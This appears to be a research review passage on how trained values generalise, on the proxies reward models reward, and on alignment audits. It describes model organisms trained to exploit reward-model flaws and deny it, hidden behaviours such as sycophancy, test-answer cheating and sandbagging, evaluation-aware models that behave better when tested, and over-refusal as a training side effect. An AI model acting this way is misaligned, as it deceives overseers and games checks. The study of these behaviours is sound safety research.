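| Persona vector | They subtracted the model's average activations on opposing responses from those on supporting ones |
| Gradient | They averaged the directions in which the DPO loss would push the activations |

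Across all the models and training methods, the best activation-based representations reached a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured scores, against 0.05 for a text model given written definitions. The text model did much better with example responses, but still worse than the activation-based methods. How a model applies a value evidently predicts generalisation much better than how someone defines it.

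Even a perfect similarity measure could not reach a correlation of 1. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, but training on frankness may affect tact differently than training on tact affects frankness. If the two scores are 0.3 and −0.1, a similarity measure has to make the same prediction for both. Liu and colleagues estimated the resulting ceiling by correlating each table of scores with a symmetrical version of itself, and the average was 0.89.

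A correlation of 0.45 is useful for deciding what to check first. If the similarities and scores roughly follow a joint normal distribution, the method would correctly identify the larger of two randomly chosen effects about 65% of the time. Using written descriptions would give about 52%, and a method at the ceiling about 86%. A developer about to train a model on frankness could use the ranking to choose which other values to test most carefully.

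The ranking does not show how large an effect will be or whether training will strengthen or weaken a particular value. Measuring the effects on another model would be more accurate when that is practical. DPO scores for the smaller Olmo and Qwen models correlated at 0.89. But scores from DPO and supervised fine-tuning on the same small Olmo model correlated at only 0.65, so results from one training method may not transfer well to another.

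Persona vectors also helped predict the effects of training on several values at once. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 64 sets of six values and inserted a reply that violated the set into each test conversation. Models were more likely to return to their trained values when the vectors for those values were more similar to each other (a rank correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the values' written descriptions was not significantly correlated with this recovery. The team also used persona vectors to sort 266 values from real conversations into four groups, which matched the measured generalisation better than two existing taxonomies did.

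All of these results are about which behaviours change together, so they don't show whether a model trained on frankness learned frankness or a proxy for it. For example, if training on frank feedback made a model's answers franker and less padded, both changes could come from a preference for short, blunt answers.

### Do good traits generalise in the same way?

Good behaviour can spread beyond its training data. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning data with conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 independent tests, and its scores across all 53 were 9.1 percentage points higher on average.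 Another model, whose added conversations were all about health, did better on 17 of 19 tests on other subjects, including cheating on coding tasks.

The improvement depended on the reward. When the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following, they found no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests. The model trained on beneficial traits also refused more often, in 23.9% of responses on the alignment tests compared with 13.2%, and in 2.7% of everyday conversations compared with 1.5%. Refusals don't explain the whole improvement, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the team included only prompts that neither model refused.

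This is good evidence that beneficial behaviour generalises, but weaker evidence that it does so through the same mechanism as misalignment. The tests measured behaviour, so they cannot show whether a persona feature or some other internal change caused the improvement. The mechanisms may well differ, because a villain is a stock character in fiction that a model can play crudely across many subjects, while good conduct depends more on the details of a situation. A model that has already learned to be an assistant also shows much of that good conduct before the narrow training begins.

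Training a model to have a desirable trait can also give it undesirable ones. Liu and colleagues cite 2026 work by Ibrahim and others in which training models to be warmer and more empathetic also made them more sycophantic and less accurate.

Training may produce a general trait that is still the wrong one, like the preference for American things in the cheese example. Rewarding good judgement in health conversations might teach a model honesty, general caution or a tendency to give answers that sound responsible to a grader. The rise in refusals suggests that caution was at least part of what the OpenAI model learned. Researchers could help separate honesty from caution by asking questions that an honest model would answer bluntly and a cautious one would evade.

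## What do reward models learn to prefer?

An assistant can learn to sound responsible if its grader rewards responses that sound that way. In two-stage preference training, the grader is a reward model, a network that developers train on human comparisons so that it can score any response. Researchers can examine the reward model too, and may find a proxy there before an assistant learns it.

### From comparisons to a score

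To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its last step, which produces token probabilities, with one that produces a single number:

$$r(x, y) = w \cdot h(x, y) + b$$

Here *h* is the activation vector for response *y* to prompt *x*, *w* is a vector of learned weights called the reward head, and *b* is a constant. Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, which takes its name from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

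$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\right)\right]$$

If the winning response scores 3 and the losing one scores 1, the model gives the winner an 88% chance of being preferred (σ(2) ≈ 0.88), and the loss is 0.13. With the scores reversed, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it.

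Researchers have to infer an assistant's preferences from many choices, but they can measure a reward model's preference between two answers directly, as the difference between their scores. For example, they can add headings to an answer, keep the rest of the text the same, and see how much the score changes. They can test length or a confident tone the same way. If people tended to choose longer answers in the training comparisons, the reward model will probably score longer answers higher.

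### Splitting the score into features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM whose score is a sum over features. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, discarded the later layers, and computed the score directly from the features:

$$r(x, y) = \sum_i z_i\, w_i$$

Here *z_i* is the activity of feature *i* at the last token of the response, and *w_i* is the feature's weight in the score. The team froze the autoencoder and trained the layers below it and the weights *w_i* on about 80,000 comparisons. GPT-4o then labelled the features.

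| Label | Weight (× 10⁻⁴) | One of the texts that activated the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +8.01 | The end of a chemistry calculation |
| Ethical considerations | +7.06 | An offer to answer any other questions |
| Derogatory and offensive | −8.28 | A joke about three nationalities in a bar |
| Harmful actions and advice | −8.77 | A description of credit card theft services |

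The signs of the weights are sensible, but some of the labels seem to overstate what the features represent. The feature labelled "ethical considerations" is active on an offer to answer more questions, which is a stock closing line. Another feature with a positive weight, labelled "guidance and support", is active on "Take care!" SARM computes its score at the last token, so it could easily learn to reward a polite sign-off, and someone reading only the labels would miss this.

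Zhang and colleagues also increased the weight of the feature most closely associated with safe answers. The scores of good answers to safety questions rose, and other scores barely moved. This difference is largely due to arithmetic, because changing a feature's weight can affect only the responses that activate it. The test shows where the feature is active, but the feature could still represent the usual wording of refusals rather than safety.

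### A long answer and a short one

Suppose two answers explain equally well how to descale a kettle, but one uses three times as many words. The table splits their scores the way SARM does, using illustrative numbers.

| Feature | Weight | Activity, short answer | Activity, long answer | Points, short answer | Points, long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct instructions | 1.0 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
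| Length | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Confident tone | 0.2 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Total | | | | 2.9 | 3.7 |

The long answer leads by 0.8 points, so the model gives it a 69% chance of being preferred, which is σ(0.8). Setting the weight of length to zero leaves 2.4 points for the short answer and 2.2 for the long one, and the long answer's chance falls to σ(−0.2), or 45%. It should be 50%, because the two answers are equally good. The remaining gap comes from the short answer's more confident tone, a second proxy that had partly offset the effect of length and now decides which answer the model prefers.

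### Tracing features back to the training data

Researchers can also study an existing reward model without rebuilding it. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, fitted sparse autoencoders to two small Llama reward models that they had trained on about 102,000 comparisons related to safety. They added up each feature's activity over all the preferred responses (*h⁺*) and all the rejected ones (*h⁻*), then computed

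$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

The constant *C* prevents rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated the safety relevance of the features with the largest positive or negative scores, and the team kept the 32 with the top rating. Their topics include refusals to help with crime, the protection of personal data, insults and hacking. In a small test, multiplying one feature's activity by five raised the scores of preferred answers by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety comparisons and 0.02 in 20 ordinary chats.

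Shi and colleagues also used the 32 features to rank the training comparisons by how much safer the preferred response looked than the rejected one. When they reversed the labels of the top 5% and retrained the smaller model, its accuracy on a safety test fell from 92.3% to 71.8%, while its accuracy on ordinary chat rose slightly. When they reversed a random 5% instead, safety accuracy was 92.8%. Removing the lowest-ranked 4% of comparisons raised safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2% in the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% in the larger one.

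Some of the low-ranked comparisons contain labelling mistakes, but others may be worth keeping. In one that may be worth keeping, a user asks how to make an animated GIF from a copyrighted cartoon for personal use. The preferred response helps, and the rejected one refuses to assist with "illegal activities". The refusal activates a feature that supposedly represents safety, so the comparison gets a low rank and becomes a candidate for removal. Removing many comparisons like this could teach a reward model to favour refusal in general, which is a proxy for safety.

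### Suppressing a preference for formatting

RM-Bench, a test of reward models, varies the style of right and wrong answers. The right answer has better formatting in Easy comparisons, the wrong answer does in Hard ones, and the formatting matches in Normal ones. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested six reward models based on Llama 3.1-8B. On average, the models were right in 88.1% of Easy comparisons but only 46.2% of Hard ones.

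To find the features responsible, the team had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown, which marks up headings, bullet points and bold type. GPT-4.1 mini then removed the markup without changing the words. The team ran both versions through each reward model and used an existing sparse autoencoder for Llama to compare the features. They picked the ten features whose activity rose most and most consistently when the markup was present. Most of the strongest candidates were in the first few layers. The team then set the ten features to zero whenever the model scored a response, which required no retraining.

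Accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points on the Hard comparisons, to 53.5%, but fell by 5.1 points on the Easy ones and 1.0 point on the Normal ones. The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from about 42 points to 30, so most of the models' sensitivity to style remained. The procedure also worked for politeness. Adding phrases such as "glad to help" to wrong answers in mathematics and coding lowered one model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and suppressing politeness features raised it to 66.0%.

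A cruder method did much worse. When Sun and colleagues subtracted the average difference between the activations for formatted and plain answers, overall accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%, where guessing would give 50%. One model apparently went from preferring formatted answers to preferring plain ones, as its accuracy fell from 88.9% to 20.8% on Easy comparisons and rose from 47.3% to 81.5% on Hard ones.

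The automatic labels were a poor guide to these features. One feature was labeled as representing data structures and functions in programming, but it was active on the asterisks and underscores that mark emphasis, whatever the subject. Anyone relying on the label could have mistaken a preference for bold type for a preference for technical content.

### How often does rewording flip a preference?

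If a reward model's score depended only on what an answer says, rewording the answer would not change the model's preference. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests this on four reward models, using comparisons about harmlessness and truthfulness that each model initially got right. The researchers found the five tokens in each answer that most affected the difference in scores and had GPT-4o reword the text there without changing its meaning. They repeated this until the preference flipped, up to 15 times. The preference flipped in 28% to 64% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

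The researchers searched for wording that would cause a flip, so ordinary rewording should not be expected to produce these rates. The search also did not distinguish flips of strong preferences from flips of near ties. Still, the models' scores clearly depended on word choice as well as content.

In another test, the researchers gave the better answer a warning that it might be harmful and the worse answer an assurance that it was safe. This flipped between 24% and 99% of preferences. The test is a less convincing check of whether models ignore changes that preserve meaning, since a reader might reasonably take the warning as information about the answer.

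The researchers then trained a small correction to the score, based on sparse autoencoder features. On the harmlessness data, it restored 81% to 100% of the preferences that the added phrases had flipped, but only about 20% to 65% of those flipped by rewording. The corrections for rewording also reversed 2% to 15% of the preferences that had been right on the original text. For one model, the correction for added phrases restored 69% of flipped preferences, down from 81%, when the phrases were unlike those used to train it. Suppressing 200 suspect features instead sometimes did more damage, cutting one model's accuracy on a general test from 83.0% to 59.6%.

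### Editing the reward head

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) measured how often reward models agree with people when style and preference conflict. It used 1,000 comparisons from a public collection of human votes. In each, people preferred the shorter answer, and the other answer was at least 1.3 times as long with at least as much formatting. On average, five reward models agreed with the human choice 32.8% of the time.

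The team trained an autoencoder with designated features for seven attributes, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each attribute they computed *C*, the direction in which activations tend to shift as the feature becomes more active, and reduced the reward head's dependence on it:

$$w' = w - \lambda\, \frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\, C$$

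At λ = 1, movement along *C* no longer affects the score. The method chooses which attributes to edit based on the responses in a new dataset, without using the human preferences. Combining up to four edits raised agreement with those preferences from 32.8% to 50.8% on comparisons chosen because length favored the response people rejected. This is a large improvement, but it is only about as accurate as random guessing.

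Finding a feature for length was not enough to remove length's influence on the score. When Liu and colleagues edited the head along the feature's decoder vector, accuracy rose by only about half a point on each of three tests, whereas a single edit along *C* raised it by 6 to 16 points. The decoder vector is the direction that best helps to rebuild the activations, but the score may depend on length through other directions that vary with length.

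### When length is a sign of quality

A longer answer is sometimes better because it includes a step the shorter one leaves out. If a reward model detects completeness mainly through length, removing the length feature also removes most of its ability to detect the missing step. Formatting can also indicate quality, since a numbered list may make instructions easier to follow.

Sun and colleagues found signs of this when they took the ten formatting features from one reward model and suppressed them in another, Tulu. Accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on Hard comparisons but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on Easy ones. It also fell from 73.8% to 63.4% on Normal comparisons, which is more telling because both answers there have the same formatting, so a preference for formatting can't help. They suggest that Tulu used these features to judge clarity or structure.

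Liu and colleagues limited this kind of damage by rejecting any edit that lowered accuracy on ordinary comparisons by more than two points. The limit evidently reduced the gains on the Hard comparisons. In one model, a single full-strength edit would have raised accuracy on them by 22.8 points, but the selected edit raised it by 9.2. How much length should count depends on the question, so no single weight can be right for both a request for a definition and a request for a repair manual.

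### From the reward model to the assistant

Even an exact list of weights describes only one reward model. If the preferred cheese in every training comparison was both cheap and American, another model trained on the same data might weight origin instead of price.

Liu and colleagues used one unedited reward model to train two assistants with reinforcement learning. The average answer grew more in Qwen3-4B (from 274 to 331 words) than in Llama-3.2-3B (from 301 to 318). Sycophancy, as judged by Claude Sonnet 5, rose more in Llama (from 0.06 to 0.11) than in Qwen (from 0.06 to 0.08). These are single comparisons with no error estimates, but they suggest that two assistants can learn different habits from the same flawed reward model. With the edited reward model, answers averaged 285 words for Qwen and 291 for Llama, and sycophancy fell below its starting level in both, so the flaws did contribute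 to the habits.

A flaw in a reward model therefore shows which proxy training rewarded, but the assistant may not have adopted that proxy. If the reward model favors long answers, for example, the assistant might be unaffected, learn to write long answers, or learn the broader aim of pleasing the reward model. Researchers have deliberately trained that broader aim into one model to test auditing methods. Assistants trained with DPO have no separate reward model to inspect, but researchers could train one on the same comparisons and inspect it for likely proxies. In either case, they would have specific proxies to test for in the assistant.

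## How well do internal methods work in audits?

In March 2025, a group led by Anthropic published an experiment in which they deliberately trained a model to please reward models in general, then asked teams who did not know this to work out what was wrong with it. The researchers call this kind of investigation an alignment audit, a systematic check of whether a model that seems well behaved is pursuing something its developers did not intend. Because the researchers knew what they had trained the model to do, they could grade the teams' answers, which nobody can do when auditing an ordinary commercial model.

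### Training a model to please reward models

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues began by inventing 52 flaws that reward models might have. For example, a reward model might give recipes higher scores for containing chocolate, whatever the dish, favour unidiomatic variable names in Python code, or penalise advice to see a doctor. The team then generated abstracts, company memos, webinar transcripts and other documents that describe these flaws as real. Some cite an Oxford study that does not exist. Training Claude 3.5 Haiku on these documents taught it about the flaws but did not yet reward it for exploiting them.

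The team then trained the model to exploit 47 of the flaws and held out the other five. They first used supervised fine-tuning on about 70,000 example responses, chosen so that none of those five could apply. They then used reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that had the 47 flaws and neither rewarded nor penalized exploiting the other five. At first, the model sometimes admitted what it was doing when asked. To stop this, the team made one of the 47 flaws a severe penalty for such admissions, and the reinforcement learning included questions designed to elicit them.

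A model could fit this training by learning 47 separate habits or by learning one general objective. The held-out flaws distinguish the two. For each flaw, Marks and colleagues measured

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{number of responses that apply the flaw}}{\text{number of responses where it could apply}}$$

A flaw's rate is the share of relevant responses that show it, so a model that put chocolate in 90 of 200 recipes would have a rate of 45%. After training only on the documents about reward models, the model had rates similar to those of the original Claude 3.5 Haiku. Fine-tuning then raised the rates for the 47 flaws it rewarded, as expected, and also for the five it never rewarded. Two other ways of dividing the flaws into rewarded and unrewarded groups gave similar results. When the team skipped the documents, the model generalised much less to the unrewarded flaws, so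 this generalisation depended on what the model had read about reward models.

In a second test, the model read several news articles, one of which announced a new flaw, such as a fondness for needless code blocks. It then answered a question about a different article. To check that the model had not simply become suggestible, the team repeated the test with articles that attributed the preference to four other groups, including mathematicians and academic reviewers. The score is the average difference:

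$$S = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{e=1}^{4}\left[P(\text{applies it} \mid \text{reward models like it}) - P(\text{applies it} \mid \text{group } e \text{ likes it})\right]$$

If the model added code blocks 40% of the time after reading that reward models like them, and 10% of the time for each of the other groups, *S* would be 0.30. The actual score was close to zero before fine-tuning and rose throughout it.

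This is better evidence of a general objective than most tests of generalisation provide. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a shorter account of the work, points out that nothing links the 52 behaviours except the model's knowledge that reward models score them highly. By this report's definition, the model had learned a value, though an undesirable one.

Marks and colleagues also define an objective by behaviour. A model has an objective if it acts consistently with pursuing it across many settings, including new ones, whether or not it represents the objective internally. This test therefore judges the findings of internal methods against a behavioural standard.

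### Four teams and 450 needles

In the audit, the teams first looked for anything concerning, then had to explain one odd behaviour, the model's tendency to end poems with a stanza about the poem itself. The fine-tuning data contained no examples of this held-out flaw. To succeed, a team had to attribute the behaviour to reward-model flaws that the model had learned about, and list more than 90% of those flaws.

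| Team | Access | What led to the answer | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | A feature for reward-model flaws | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Features, along with responses whose opening words the team supplied | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no autoencoders | Supplied openings and keyword searches of the data | 10 |
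| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Did not find the answer | More than 70 |

About 450 of the roughly 4.5 million text sequences in the training data (0.01%) were the invented documents. Once a team found one, it could get the full list of flaws by searching for more of these documents or by asking the model about the Oxford study. The hours in the table are how long each team took to find its first invented document.

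Team 1 was a single researcher, who gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and read through the features active at the full stop. One feature, almost 200 down the list, responded to descriptions of flaws in reward models. It would have been among the first few dozen at the word "behaviors". The researcher worked in New York and finished before most of the team's Californian members were awake. The organisers then split the team in two so that the others could carry on, and as a result two teams used autoencoders.

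Team 2 started by cataloguing the model's odd behaviours. It found a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed course to do something reward models supposedly like, such as recommending a film, and then examined features with similar decoder vectors. When the team later gave the model a list of the odd behaviours it had found, the eighth most active feature was one for reward-model flaws.

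Team 3 started the model's answer with words that suggested private notes. In hundreds of samples, some continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the data for those terms when another search succeeded by luck. It had looked up Carlos Mendoza, a name from one of the fine-tuning examples, and found an invented document about a different Carlos Mendoza. The language model that generated the data apparently tended to reuse the name.

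Team 4 came close at times, for example when it noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10 on average. But it identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never found their cause. Marks and colleagues suspect that without the fine-tuning data, the team had too many possibilities to consider. In particular, it could not rule out that developers had trained each odd behaviour into the model separately. The other teams could see that the fine-tuning data contained no examples of some behaviours, which is strong evidence against that explanation.

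*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, concludes from the game that success relied heavily on access to the training data. Comparing Team 4 with the first two teams does not isolate the effect of the data, because Team 4 also lacked the weights. Comparing Team 4 with Team 3 comes closer, because Team 3 had the weights but in practice only prompted the model. The main difference in access between these two teams was therefore the data, although they also differed in size and background.

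### What did the sparse autoencoders add?

The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder, and the team without weights or data failed. The researchers at first thought interpretability had exposed something hidden in the model. They then tried semantic search, which takes much less compute. It uses a small, separate language model to turn texts into vectors and ranks documents by their similarity to a query. With Team 1's sentence as the query, one of the invented documents ranked 20th among the 4.5 million sequences.

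The search never used the model under audit, so it cannot have extracted anything hidden in it. Team 1's sentence and the documents are both about an AI behaving badly, so the autoencoder feature may have been active only because the subjects were similar.

The autoencoders did better the less the query resembled the documents. If the model adds chocolate to an omelette recipe, searching the data for that recipe returns more recipes, but the features active while the model writes it include some for reward-model flaws as well as some for cooking. Marks and colleagues also examined the features active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, across 100 ordinary conversations. Of the autoencoder's million features, 83 were active there more than 90% of the time, and two of these concerned reward-model flaws. A text search could not have found this, because the conversations had nothing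 to do with reward models.

It is less clear whether these features cause the behaviour. Anthropic says in its shorter account that switching them on and off shows that they cause the chocolate behaviour. In the paper, steering with the features had large effects, but for some flaws, strengthening the feature made the behaviour less likely. The features also stood out more clearly when the steering was strong than when it was weak. Strong steering can easily push a model into activations it would never normally reach, so these results support a connection between the features and the behaviour but don't establish that the model uses the features to exploit the flaws.

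The autoencoders also had the advantage of being trained on data that included the invented documents, so the texts that most activated a feature for reward-model flaws could themselves explain the flaws. Few real audits would offer this advantage, because an ordinary model's objective may never be written down in its training data. Marks and colleagues conclude that interpretability can in principle be valuable in audits, but that four teams of different sizes cannot show whether it is in practice.

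### The open replication

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) rebuilt the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, using the same documents but replacing reinforcement learning with DPO, and released the model and its data. The model again exploited held-out flaws. A version with only supervised fine-tuning on high-scoring responses generalised worse, so the training method seems to affect whether a model learns the general objective or something closer to the separate habits.

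The Llama replica also revealed its objective less often than the original model. In the original study, when the researchers had the model write the user's side of the conversation, 1.2% of the conversations revealed something about the flaws. When they had it continue a text describing the assistant in the third person, the rate was 11.4%. Both methods also worked on the replica until the team trained it against adversarial questioning, after which the rates fell almost to zero.

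A sparse autoencoder still contained a relevant feature, even though its developers had trained it on the ordinary Llama model without the invented documents. The feature was among the 20 most active where the assistant's turn begins. It was also active on the invented documents and when the model exploited different flaws by citing a country's population, recommending a film or urging the user to vote. This suggests that the model connected the behaviours internally, as one would expect if they served a single objective.

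But the researchers already knew what they were looking for. In the original Llama model, the same feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, and to some material about machine learning. An auditor who interpreted the feature from that text might have concluded that the model was interested in science. The team did not run another auditing game and says it does not know whether the feature would have helped in one.

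### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

One model and four teams are too few for comparing methods. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 models and replaces the human teams with an investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which can repeat an audit as often as needed. Each model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others depend on the context, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

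The team trained each behaviour into four models, two using transcripts that demonstrate it and two using documents that describe it. They then trained one model in each pair not to confess using supervised fine-tuning, and the other using KTO, which also penalised examples of confession. KTO was more effective. According to Sheshadri and colleagues' announcement of the benchmark, it reduced the confession rate on test prompts from about 51% to about 2% in document-trained models, and from about 9% to about 1% in transcript-trained models.

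The agent could talk to the model in all 13 settings, and in 12 of them it also had one extra tool. Five of these tools were internal: features from a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle, a method that reads the model's provisional predictions at a middle layer, and two kinds of steering. At the end, the agent submitted up to ten guesses and succeeded if any described the hidden behaviour, which is a generous standard. The team ran each setting 16 times on each model, for a total of 896 runs per setting.

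With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in about 37% of runs according to the announcement and 35.5% according to the paper. The three best tools were all behavioural, with success rates of 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%. They have the audited model complete plain text, write the user's messages or continue an answer someone else began, and a helper model generates many varied prompts for them. Without the helper model, the same techniques did no better than conversation.

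The internal tools depended heavily on how the team had trained the model:

| Behaviour learned from | Training against confession | Average effect of the five internal tools | Text completion with a helper model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Supervised | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% | 86.6% |
| Documents | KTO | Success fell by 3.5 points | 82.6% |
| Transcripts | Supervised | Almost none | A modest gain |
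| Transcripts | KTO | Success fell by 3.8 points | At most 2.1 points above conversation |

The internal tools helped only in the first row, where the models were easiest to audit by any method. In the last row, where the models were hardest to audit, no tool raised success by more than 2.1 points. Training on transcripts is more like ordinary fine-tuning than training on documents about a model's own quirks, so the bottom half of the table is probably the better guide to commercial models. But all 56 models are narrow fine-tunes, which tend to leave traces that are unusually easy to read. A behaviour that emerged gradually from varied training might be even harder to find.

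A tool can be very useful in particular cases even if its average result doesn't show it. One behaviour, scepticism about regulating AI, appears only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. On the document-trained model with supervised training against confession, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by conversation, in 8 with the autoencoder and in 14 with the activation oracle. The autoencoder showed features for regulation and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. But two of the behavioural tools found the scepticism in 15 runs.

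No internal tool helped the agent audit the model that praises Anthropic researchers. When the agent had the model write users' messages, many of the users worked at Anthropic, and the agent identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The tools that read activations used 50 generic prompts, where a preference that depends on the user's employer might not be active. Averaging activations over unrelated text has the same weakness.

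Behavioural methods are not always enough. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game by Taylor and others in which teams that could only prompt the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming. The task in AuditBench is also easier than the one in the earlier game, because an agent succeeds by naming the behaviour and does not have to say whether it comes from a general objective or a habit.

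### Why good evidence did not lead to the right answer

Some tools produced useful evidence but still performed badly in the audits. Before the full runs, Sheshadri and colleagues gave each tool's output to a language model and asked whether it contained information that would identify the true behaviour. Some tools passed this test but did not help the agent. The team calls this the tool-to-agent gap and traces it to three causes.

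In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, agents never used it. The helper version reliably revealed some behaviours in document-trained models, but agents with the plain version succeeded on those behaviours only about 15% of the time. When agents could write the start of the model's answer, they often chose words the model would probably have produced anyway.

Tools could also distract the agents. One setting gave the agent summaries of test conversations from Petri, an automated auditor whose standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage. Agents that read the summaries asked the model about a third as many questions, and half of these agents used their questions to follow up ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the hidden behaviour. Steering the model towards honesty had the worst result of any tool, lowering overall success from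 35.5% to 22.3%. Steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agents then investigated those faults.

Finally, an agent can have the right evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, a strong hint to anyone who already knows the answer, but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Unlike the language model that judged the tools' output, which only had to recognise the answer, the agents had to think of it themselves.

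Most demonstrations of interpretability methods resemble the judge's task more than the agent's. A researcher who already knows about the chocolate recipes will notice a feature that is active on them. AuditBench suggests discounting such demonstrations quite heavily. The discount should perhaps shrink as agents improve, since the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model and could generate only 25,000 tokens per audit.

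A newer result from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues is more encouraging. They gave agents natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences, and had them investigate an intentionally misaligned model from start to finish. These agents outperformed the baselines and could succeed even without the model's training data, which Team 4 had badly needed. Sentences may suit a language-model agent better than lists of features, but the comparison covers only one benchmark and the descriptions still contain invented details.

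### Did the model recognise the test?

When developers audit a model for release, they have no known answer to check their findings against. They usually report the results in a system card, a document that accompanies the model and describes how they tested it. A model that behaves well throughout the audit may have learned the intended values, or it may have learned to behave well when a situation looks like a test. The second would be a surface pattern, and more tests of the same kind would not expose it.

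Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Sometimes the model mentions the test in its answer or written reasoning, and sometimes the recognition is detectable only in its activations. This awareness seems to be a common result of current training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes an experiment on training models not to scheme. The researchers removed every example that mentioned being evaluated from one stage of the training data, but the model still mentioned it more often as training went on.

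Evaluation awareness has already limited what outside testers can conclude. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found so much of it in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that the company did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. It also reports that the evaluator METR named this awareness as its main concern about Anthropic's assessment of the model.

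Researchers can use internal methods to check whether a model represents a situation as a test even when the model doesn't say so, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did for Opus 4.6. They can also suppress that representation during the audit, by steering the model away from directions or features related to testing, and see whether it behaves worse.

The Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card (2025) reports an early example. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, the model misbehaved more often, so some of its good conduct evidently depended on recognising tests. This fits the finding of Kutasov and colleagues that the model's good results on a blackmail test did not carry over to very different situations.

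Anthropic got a different result when it applied the same method to a later Claude model. Steering made the model mention tests less often but had little effect on how often it misbehaved. This is only mildly reassuring, because the model still mentioned tests sometimes, and whatever recognition remained could have been enough to keep it from misbehaving. A rise in misbehaviour is also ambiguous, unless steering with random vectors of the same size causes no such rise.

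### What recent system cards measured

Anthropic has since made such measurements a regular part of its system cards. The 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has sections on measuring unspoken evaluation awareness, on inhibiting the internal representations of that awareness, and on whether the model considered its graders during training without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the findings, reports internal evidence that the model considered, without saying so, that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

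Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). For their system card, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit of the model's behaviour. A judge then scored the evidence of evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made.

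Mythos 5.2 reached 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures are not comparable with the 29% for Mythos Preview, which is the share of transcripts where the model considered that it might be in a test, whether or not this affected anything.

The figures show how often recognition seemed to matter, but not what difference it made. The main complaint in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) is that the system card gives little or no estimate of the size or even the direction of the effect. A transcript could score 6 whether the model refused a harmful request because it suspected a test or took a risk because it thought nothing was at stake. The score is also a judge's interpretation of internal readings, so it is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment that suppresses the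 representation.

Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much misconduct could be hidden. Let *a* be the share of transcripts in which recognition shapes the model's choices, and let *m* be the overall rate of misconduct. Then

$$m = a\,m_{\text{recognised}} + (1 - a)\,m_{\text{other}}$$

Suppose the model misbehaves in 2% of all transcripts, but never when recognition shapes its choices. With *a* at 0.43, the rate in the other transcripts is 2%/0.57, or 3.5%. If recognition were spread evenly over the scenarios, removing it would raise the overall rate from 2% to 3.5%, which is less than double.

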